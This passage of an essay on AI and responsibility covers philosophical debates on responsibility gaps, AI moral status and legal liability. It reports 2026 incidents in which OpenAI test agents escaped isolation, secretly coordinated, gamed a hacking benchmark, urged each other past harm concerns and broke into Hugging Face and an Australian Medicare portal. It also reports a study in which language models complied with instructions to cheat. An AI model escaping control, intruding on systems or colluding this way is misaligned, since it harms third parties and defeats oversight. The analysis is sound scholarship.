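Philosophers have proposed many other answers. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the philosophers into those who doubt that the gap exists, those who accept that it exists but see little cause for concern, and those who worry about it, some of whom hope to close it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) doubts that autonomous machines create a gap in responsibility. He treats responsibility as flexible and made up of several parts. An act may reflect badly on someone's character, oblige them to explain themselves, or make it appropriate for others to penalise them, but not always all three. After the bombing, the general who approved the aircraft may owe the families an explanation of what the tests showed and why she used it anyway, even if the bombing reveals nothing bad about her character.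 The government can ground the aircraft and pay compensation.

This disputes the conclusion rather than the premises about learning and supervision, because people may still have duties to explain and repair a harm for which nobody can be blamed. It also meets part of Sparrow's demand, since the families learn who sent the aircraft and why. But they may never learn why it bombed their relatives, because nobody may be able to extract its reasons from a neural network.

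*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that much of the dispute repeats an older one about the "reactive attitudes", which are responses to other people's conduct such as resentment and gratitude. An explanation from a blameless general fills the gap if being responsible can mean owing an explanation, but not if someone is responsible only when it makes sense to resent them. Two philosophers could therefore agree on every fact about the bombing and still disagree about whether it left a gap.

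Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility harder to deal with, but argues that this is because many people are responsible for the same harm. People designed, tested and bought the aircraft, and somebody wrote the rules for using it. None of them controlled the bombing, but each controlled something that contributed to it. The death in Tempe fits this description. Investigators found fault with both Uber and the safety driver, but only the safety driver was convicted. When so many people are responsible, most of them may in practice escape punishment.

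Kiener's abundance account doesn't help when everyone was careful, because adding together the contributions of ten people who each took proper care does not produce one guilty person. The account is most convincing where several people were each a little careless, which is probably common.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call a "blank check". This is meant to remove the unfairness of blaming the commander, since she would have volunteered.

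People do accept responsibility in this way for some things. A father may pay for a window his daughter broke without claiming that he broke it. A general could similarly promise to resign after any unlawful killing by her aircraft, which would give her a strong reason to test it properly. But signing a form could not make her guilty of murder. If a court imprisoned her for a massacre she had taken every reasonable step to prevent, her consent would make the punishment less unfair, but the court would still be punishing an innocent person.

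### Computers as surrogates

While the replies so far look for a responsible human, Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, reconsider whether the machine can be a moral agent. Johnson had argued in 2006 that computers could not be moral agents because they have no intentions of their own. Johnson and Powers observe that some human agents, such as stockbrokers, lawyers and singers' managers, also act for others, pursuing their clients' interests. The morality of such a job depends largely on the role. A computer might have this kind of moral agency without being intelligent or conscious.

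If a broker falls below a certain standard of diligence, or does something she had no authority to do, the client can sue her. Johnson and Powers suggest developing such standards for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts the agents into operation. They also stress that an agent needs accurate information. A human broker often has to find it herself, whereas a computer depends on its program and the person it serves for it.

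Under the model, the aircraft would have no authority to attack people who have surrendered, and diligence might require it to look for white flags before firing. Investigators could then conclude that it had failed in its role without deciding whether it was wicked or could suffer. If it had no way to recognise a white flag, the failure would lie with whoever equipped it.

The model gives a reason to reject Sparrow's claim that an autonomous agent's acts cannot be anyone else's responsibility. A lawyer chooses her own tactics in court, but she does so for a client. Similarly, the aircraft chooses its target as part of a task that the air force gave it. The model is less useful for assigning blame. A lawyer who goes too far can lose her licence, and her client may not be to blame. If the aircraft goes too far, it has failed to meet a clear standard, but there is still nobody to punish.

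In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will both die without it. A doctor who chooses between them may do nothing wrong and still feel terrible about it for years. If a machine chooses by acceptable criteria, no one has to carry that burden. Danaher accepts Matthias's whole argument and denies only that its conclusion is always bad. His reply doesn't excuse the aircraft, because killing prisoners is simply wrong, whereas there is a moral reason for each choice in the hospital. Relief from a moral burden can also tempt people to do things they would otherwise refuse.

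### Cheating with a machine's help

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They recruited Americans online to watch ten die rolls on a screen and report the results, at one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

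In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a simple program do it. People who used the program instructed it in one of three ways, and their honesty varied greatly.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
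| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people let those offered the program decide whether to use it. About half did, and their results were very similar.

The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set the dial all the way to accuracy, and someone who left it near the middle may not have thought of this as lying. However, the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories. People who would not type a false six seemed quite willing to ask for more profit and let the program work out how to get it.

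The dial is also a problem for Matthias. The program changed rolls at random to reach the total a participant had asked for, so no participant could predict which rolls it would misreport. His first premise implies that they lacked control over each lie. But a person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" is plainly responsible for the lies that follow. An officer who tells a weapon to keep the cost of prisoners to a minimum would be responsible in the same way. Like the worm, this is an easy case because the person wanted the result, so it doesn't change the case of the careful hospital.

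The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no statistically significant difference between those for humans and those for machines. The machines were large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When the instructions asked for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. In this study and a similar one about tax, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though they earned more by obeying.

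A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to restrain most of the models. The most effective measure was a sentence in the user's message flatly prohibiting misreporting the rolls. All four models are now out of date, the sums of money were tiny, and every human participant was American. The experiments varied how people gave instructions, but did not test whether calling the program a tool made any difference.

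If people refuse orders more often than machines do, replacing them with machines removes a safeguard. A pilot ordered to bomb prisoners may refuse, and the law relies on such refusals, since it expects soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders. A tool that doesn't carry out its user's commands is normally defective, but an army ought to want a weapon that won't carry out commands like this one.

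### Calling it an agent

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait made with AI, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The publicity credited an algorithm. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and nothing went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose code Obvious had apparently adapted.

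Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, wrote two versions of a short story about a similar artwork. One described the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other as an artist in its own right. They gave each participant one version and asked how responsible everyone in the story was. Judging from the published statistics, there were at least 320 participants. In some stories the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it led to a fine for breaching copyright.

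Readers of the "agent" version assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the AI, and more to the AI itself and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm. When they divided $400,000 in prizes or fines among the humans, they likewise allocated less to the artist and more to the technologist. The artist still came first overall with both versions.

Describing the AI as an agent moved some responsibility from the user to the developer. If the same is true of weapons, a general accused of a massacre would benefit from saying that the system made its own decision, while the manufacturer would benefit from calling it a tool. But a study of pictures is weak evidence about weapons. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the "agent" version changed what the AI did as well as the words used to describe it. Epstein and colleagues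 also point out that the results show how people assign responsibility, which may not be how they should.

In a separate study, the same researchers found that people who saw the AI as more human-like rated its responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 for everyone else. Someone who sees a machine this way may also wonder whether people can wrong it.

### What people might owe a machine

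Sparrow argues that the capacity to suffer would make it possible to punish the aircraft, but would also give it a claim to decent treatment. The tool classification rules out any such claim, and Gunkel objects that it does so by assumption. If machines are by definition only instruments for human purposes, as the instrumental theory holds, it hardly makes sense to ask whether one has rights, and nobody has to examine the machine to answer.

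This is a fair criticism. Farmers breed sheep for human purposes, and most sheep would not exist otherwise, but a sheep can still suffer. So the fact that people make and use computers doesn't show whether anyone owes a computer anything. Gunkel, writing about robots that care for patients at home, is not satisfied with treating them either as mere tools or as companions.

The usual reply is that machines, unlike sheep, cannot feel pain. Gunkel mentions Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student hurts it. The cry is poor evidence of pain, because its makers built it in for training, and a doll can cry too. His other points are better. Nobody can observe another being's pain directly. Dennett argued that nobody can build a computer that feels pain as long as people cannot agree on what pain is. And building one to settle the matter might itself be cruel.

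Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, avoid claims about existing machines. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them that explains why.
2. There could be AIs that do not differ from human beings in any relevant way.

It follows that there could be AIs that deserve about as much consideration as human beings. The first premise is hard to reject, since without it anyone could favour one group over another for no reason. In support of the second premise, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties matter directly, so being made of silicon is not in itself a relevant difference.

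Schwitzgebel and Garza support this by imagining a woman whose surgeons replace a damaged part of her brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job. She keeps her rights. If the surgeons continue until the whole brain is artificial, there is no obvious point at which she loses them. The example assumes that an artificial brain could preserve consciousness, which a sceptic will deny. But their argument requires only that one possible AI be conscious, and they note that even John Searle, a famous critic of AI, saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand language.

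Another objection is that people can back up an AI and restore it, so destroying one is less serious than killing a person. This may well be true of some AIs. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that engineers could build an AI as unique and fragile as a human being, and that a machine with a thousand years ahead of it might lose more by dying than an eighty-year-old woman would.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that people who created an AI with moral claims would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. Bryson wanted developers to avoid building such AIs. Schwitzgebel and Garza would permit it, but they advise against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. They also want an AI's appearance and behaviour to give people an accurate impression of its status. A weapon that screamed when hit but felt nothing would break that rule.

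Their argument refutes the claim that an AI could *never* be more than a tool. It does not support the idea that an AI deserves moral consideration because it acts autonomously, since the AIs they have in mind can reason and also feel joy and suffering. An aircraft can choose a target that nobody specified without feeling anything, and a newborn baby can suffer even though it chooses almost nothing. If moral status depends on pleasure and pain, making the aircraft more autonomous does not bring it closer to moral status. Philosophers who follow Kant and emphasise rationality might be slower to deny moral status to a very capable machine, but they ask whether it can reason about what it ought to do, and selecting targets is not enough to show that.

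## AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of two other organisations. Nobody had ordered them to, just as nobody ordered the aircraft in Sparrow's example to bomb soldiers who had surrendered. The harm was far smaller, but the question of who should answer for it is similar. OpenAI had built the agents, given them their tasks and run them on its own systems, so there was no customer to share the responsibility.

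### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that attacked it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from the internet. It ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to see what the models could do.

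OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some tasks may have had no known solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for answers. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took login credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, about 700 agents took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

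Much of this effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had found the answer. Most of them had already obtained it by cheating, but they kept going because, according to a published description of the test, they also had to find it in the intended way.

The agents also wrote down their reasoning. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Another paused to consider the harm it might do, and a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

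Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were behind the attack.

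OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. The technical report that OpenAI published in August includes these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
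- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The report concedes that, in hindsight, some signs could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI has therefore accepted that its models carried out the attack and that its safeguards were inadequate. But it describes what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Unlike the ExploitGym agents, it had permission to use the internet.

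Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent broke in, read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

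Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The government's systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Albanese told reporters that investigators would ask why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

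In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer repeated the company's apology to a parliamentary inquiry (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The company also admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026), but said that the model had taken actions "that we had not authorised it to take" (Edison, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*).

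Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also breached other organisations during tests. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### Did anyone intend it?

Under the tool classification, it is easy to say who broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. OpenAI did, because the agents were its tools and, unlike in Amazon's case against Perplexity, no customer could count as the visitor instead.

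Computer crime, however, also depends on what somebody intended or knew. The main American offence, in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Under Australia's Criminal Code, causing unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime only if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised.

Neither an employee who starts the ExploitGym test nor the employee who asked about medicine spending has the state of mind that the statutes require. The first wants the agents to break into the test programs, but she doesn't want them to break into Hugging Face and has no idea that they will. The second is a little closer to the offence, because he intended the agent to visit websites, perhaps including the portal. But he expected it to read published figures, not the files behind the portal's restrictions.

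The clearest sign of a guilty intention is the agent's own note that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". If a human hacker had written this and carried on, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of intent. But the judges in the Perplexity case held that the American statute applies only to persons, so an agent cannot commit the offence, and the people involved lacked the guilty intention it requires.

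A prosecutor could try to add the two together. Judge Murrah did something similar with State Farm, but only to decide whether it had to honour an insurance policy. The OpenAI staff who saw the warnings in May and June knew at most that some agents were getting out. Letting the tests continue may have been reckless, meaning that they consciously took an unjustified risk, but that does not show that they intended the agents to enter another company's computers. It would be different if an engineer had watched the agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and let them continue to see how far they would get. OpenAI says that it discovered the connection only on 20 July.

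Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in September that the Medicare breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The federal police later told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reported their answer in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* and also wrote that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has ruled on that.

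On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for a regulator, compulsory incident reporting and possible changes to criminal law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the review's findings. The public therefore still doesn't know what the review concluded about OpenAI's conduct.

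One option is a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded. His comparison with a gun fits the tool classification and shifts attention from the company's intent to its precautions.

Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. That offence involves a briber whose intentions a court can examine. When an AI agent breaks into a website, there may be no equivalent person, so the drafters would have to define the harm by what happened, such as the copying of restricted files. They would also have to say how much care is enough. Edison notes that the government has not yet specified what degree of knowledge or negligence would make a company guilty.

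A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations. One would stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information they must disclose about unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This protection could encourage companies to report breaches, and the government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI emailed it. None of the recommendations changes the law by itself, as the law firm Piper Alderman stresses in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

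### Was OpenAI careless?

To prove negligence, a victim would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that the harm was foreseeable, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused damage the law compensates. The victim would not have to show that anyone intended the break-ins.

The duty of care is the easiest part to establish. Buick owed one to anyone it could expect to use its cars, and a company running software that can break into computers can likewise expect that software to endanger other people's computers if it escapes. OpenAI had set up an isolated environment for this reason.

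What OpenAI could have foreseen depends on the date. Before May, it knew that AI systems sometimes cheat. Its own account describes a well-known program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points. It would be a stretch to say that anyone who knew about that program should have foreseen a break-in at Hugging Face. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the suggestion that courts should treat such failures as foreseeable in general, even when nobody could predict the particular one. This could support a duty to take precautions, but if courts applied it too readily, almost any AI test that went wrong would look negligent.

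By 7 July, a plaintiff would no longer need such a general argument. Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, traced suspicious activity to the ExploitGym test, and found an internal service under hostile control. They could have foreseen that some outside organisation might be attacked, even without knowing it would be Hugging Face. California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and that description is persuasive for the events of July.

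The Medicare breach is more doubtful because it happened before the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The warning in late May concerned agents that were not supposed to be online, whereas the Medicare agent had permission to browse. A closer precedent occurred on 13 May, when an agent with internet access used somebody else's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a missing file. Staff had reason to worry about what a research agent would do when a website refused it access if they noticed this incident at the time. Whether they should have been looking for such incidents is an open question if they missed it.

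OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not appreciate the importance of the message board, which another team had noticed in May. Even if this is true, it is a weak excuse for a company, because not telling them was itself a failure of care.

As for precautions, Learned Hand's formula gives a rough idea of how careful OpenAI should have been. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation. This was a request, not a measured loss, so suppose that the real loss was a tenth of it. Suppose also that keeping the tests closed until someone understood the escapes would have cost $500,000 in delays. The longer pause was then worthwhile if the probability of such an attack was greater than

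$500,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 5%

The figures are invented, but after the escapes that OpenAI already knew about, 5% does not seem a high estimate.

OpenAI may also have had an easier precaution available, which was to keep an alarm running during the test. According to its technical report, the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The company had a good reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since a test of hacking is useless if the model refuses to hack, but that was little reason to go without an alarm. Uber similarly had an engineering reason to disable the Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe, but still needed a reliable substitute.

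In OpenAI's defence, the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which even careful people can fail to anticipate. This defence was stronger in June than after OpenAI had repaired one such flaw and restarted the tests. The company has since tightened its controls, but American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because that might discourage companies from making them.

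Damage would be the hardest part of a negligence claim for both victims to prove. Australian ministers called the effect of the Medicare breach relatively minor, and the government would have little to claim beyond the cost of investigating it. Hugging Face presumably spent much more on repairs, but courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. Hugging Face has not sued. Delangue said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

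### The lawsuits

A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking a San Francisco court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The group says the attack harmed it by forcing it to spend time educating regulators and the public. This injury seems rather indirect, since the group exists to campaign about such dangers. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

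The group relies partly on a California statute that forbids intentionally accessing and taking information without authorisation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, argues that the law should still apply even if an AI system carried out the act. He is right about attribution, but he still has to show that the act was intentional.

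State officials had been pressing OpenAI since the summer. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit on 16 November.

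Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, which would violate the state's unfair competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community. He does not need to show how much Hugging Face lost. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

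The complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change the testing would matter far more. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major lab faces. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

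Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and contrasted this with science-fiction stories about rogue AI. This is a strict form of the tool view, since it puts all the blame on the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also compared AI to cars, likening AI safeguards to the seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison suits a customer using ChatGPT better than it suits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which left their test environment with nobody directing them.

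### A tool, an animal or an employee

The choice of comparison affects how much a victim would have to prove.

| OpenAI's agent as | What the victim must show | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misused tool | Someone at OpenAI was careless | Probably yes, after the June and July warnings | Doubtful |
| An escaped animal | OpenAI kept it and it was dangerous by nature, or OpenAI knew that it was dangerous | Probably yes | Depends on what OpenAI knew by 19 June |
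| An employee who exceeded instructions | The agent did wrong in the course of its work | Probably yes | Probably yes |

Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents at Hugging Face, so "misused" is not quite the right word for the tool. Burke's comparison to a loaded gun fits better, since someone can be careless with a gun without wanting to shoot anyone. But the agents spent three days looking for a way into Hugging Face's systems, and a gun that goes off by accident does nothing similar. The tool comparison leads to a sensible rule, that the company must take care, though it describes the events rather badly.

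An escaped animal is a better comparison for these agents. Traditionally, owners are strictly liable for harm done by a tiger, but for harm done by a dog only if they knew it was dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before. The ExploitGym agents are more like the tiger, because OpenAI was running them to find out how well they could break into systems. The Medicare agent is more like the *Restatement*'s dog that fetches beer, if that dog had found the shop closed and entered through a window.

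The test of whether a particular dog has bitten before fits software agents poorly. One dog's bite is little evidence of what another dog will do, but if two agents run on the same model, or on models with similar training, what one does is good evidence of what the other might do. A company with a thousand agents should therefore not be excused for the first harm each one causes.

The animal comparison is incomplete because the agents were trying to complete tasks that OpenAI had set, while a tiger that eats a passer-by is not trying to serve its keeper. An employee who picks the lock of a government records room to finish a report is doing his job in a forbidden way. His employer may be liable, although some courts would say that burglary is too far removed from the job. The result is less clear for the agents that stopped working on their own tasks. One of them recorded that the group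 had "diverged" from the original challenge into work for the "swarm", which is closer to what the law calls a frolic, where an employee leaves his work to pursue his own purposes.

The employee comparison is the most generous to victims, because they don't have to prove that a manager was careless. It is also the furthest from current law, which doesn't treat programs as employees. For the Hugging Face attack, the animal rule seems the fairest of the three, since OpenAI chose to run a system it knew could break into computers, and no one else was in a position to contain it. Applying the rule for tigers to every agent that someone sends to look up health statistics would be harsh.

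### Intent without a mind

The employee comparison also suggests a way round the problem of intention. When a company's employee breaks into a rival's computer to help the company, the law can sometimes treat the employee's intention as the company's. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, without making the AI a legal person.

They argue that legal intent has never simply meant what someone was thinking. Their main example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably looked serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes, though companies have no minds. On this view, courts use intent to decide when legal consequences follow and who bears them.

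A court should therefore ask whether there is good reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, rather than whether the system really has intentions. It should then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay think courts can mostly do this under existing rules on agency, employment, electronic contracts and corporations. They also ran two experiments on AI agents. One tested whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal through repeated failures, and the other tested whether it comes up with negotiating strategies that nobody programmed.

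The Hugging Face agents would do well on such a test. They pursued the same goal for days, worked around obstacles and divided up the labour, and one of them noted that the attack might be unauthorised. A court could call the break-in intentional and attribute it to OpenAI without deciding whether the agents were conscious.

The objection is that this would erase an important distinction. One company might order its agent to break into a hospital and steal patient records, while another takes every reasonable precaution but its agent gets out and breaks into the hospital anyway. Because the agents behave in the same way, they have the same functional intent, and both companies would count as intentional hackers. In the farm case, by contrast, Zehmer himself signed, and a company convicted of a crime usually had at least one human employee who did something culpable.

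Gervais and Nay can reply that they would treat conduct as intentional only for specific purposes. In criminal law they favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which concern the decision to deploy the system. This is sensible and would distinguish between the two companies. It also means that functional intent would matter mainly in civil cases, where it could help a victim whose claim requires an intentional intrusion and who could otherwise recover only by proving carelessness.

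### Finding where the plan went wrong

Yao starts from the relationship between a person and an agent rather than from the agent's apparent intentions. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act intentionally by forming plans that guide and limit their later actions, and that these plans fit together when people act jointly. AI agents imitate this well enough that users treat them as partners, and harm often begins when the agent departs from what the user had in mind.

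In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to approach the organisers but not to agree to a sponsorship, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

The account distinguishes three ways in which a person and an AI system can interact, and connects each to existing law:

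- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In *collaborative planning*, the person sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
- In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its own aims or methods without checking with anyone. Courts can borrow from the rules on employees who go off on a frolic, and from strict product liability.

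A single incident can pass through more than one of these stages. The Medicare agent began in collaborative planning, because OpenAI set the topic and left the method to the agent. It drifted when the portal rejected its requests and it found another way in. Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find when the agent drifted, and would expect developers to build agents that check their limits and keep such logs.

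This is more precise than saying that somebody's tool did it, and it would help divide the cost of the Davos trip between the user and the developer. It also doesn't excuse a company just because its agent acted by itself. Yao notes that this is already not a complete defence in California.

Following an interaction to divide fault between user and developer is less helpful for the two break-ins, because OpenAI was both. At Hugging Face there was also no single interaction to follow, since hundreds of agents influenced one another through tens of thousands of messages. The company that victims would want to sue owned most of the logs, and Hugging Face had never been party to any plan.

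Under the frolic rule, employers are normally not liable for what an employee does after straying from the job, so the further an AI agent strays from its task, the more a victim has to depend on strict product liability. That usually covers products that a company has put on the market, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

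## Laws that keep the tool category and laws that replace it

Scholars compared robots with animals and employees long before any AI agent broke into a government website. In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, Lehman-Wilzig (1981) asked how the law should handle harmful acts by intelligent machines and looked for existing legal categories that might fit such machines. McNally and Inayatullah, in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, list six of his candidates: product, dangerous animal, slave, person of diminished capacity, child and legal agent.

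Suppose Rosa visits her brother, whose care robot helps him out of his armchair. Because he often tells it to hurry, the robot has learned to turn quickly. It knocks Rosa over and breaks her hip, which costs her $60,000. If the robot is a product, she sues its maker or seller. If it is a dangerous animal, its keeper may have to pay, however careful he was. If it is a slave, early Roman law would have its owner hand it over to her. If it resembles a child or a person of diminished capacity, a court would ask how much it understood. If it is a legal agent, its principal may have to pay for what it did on the job.

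Lehman-Wilzig thought the critical step was classifying a machine as a dangerous animal instead of a product. He believed this would credit the machine with consciousness and perhaps some free will, after which the law would inevitably move it towards the higher categories. This doesn't follow, because a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without any opinion about the dog's free will, and centuries of such rules have not turned dogs into legal agents. He also thought agency law was tailor-made for robots, because older textbooks allowed slaves and infants to act as agents. The American *Restatement* of 2006 has since ruled this out by requiring an agent to be a person.

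In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) argues that AI systems lie on a continuum between tools and people, and that courts should compare each one with whatever it most resembles. He takes three characteristics from the robotics scholar Ryan Calo. Embodiment is the ability to act physically on the world. Emergence is behaviour that is neither fully predictable nor random. Social valence is people's tendency to treat a machine as if it were human. Cofone thinks courts should concentrate on emergence and social valence.

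Emergence and social valence don't always occur together. A user may become devoted to a companion chatbot whose scripted replies never surprise its maker, while a trading program may behave in ways nobody expected without anyone growing attached to it. A court would learn very little from placing both halfway along a continuum from hammer to human being. It would learn more from considering the two characteristics separately, because emergence bears on what the maker could have foreseen and social valence on how far people were likely to trust the machine.

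Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose three legal tiers. An industrial robot arm would stay under product liability. The maker and supplier of a companion robot would have extra duties of care, and the robot itself would have some protections, such as against arbitrary deactivation. Only a future system deeply involved in human affairs would get limited legal personhood. Ning and Ding point out that a cleaning robot can become an elderly person's main companion without any technical change, so the maker's duties would depend partly on how lonely its customers are. Protecting such a customer from losing the robot overnight is reasonable, but a legislature could give that right to the customer instead of the robot.

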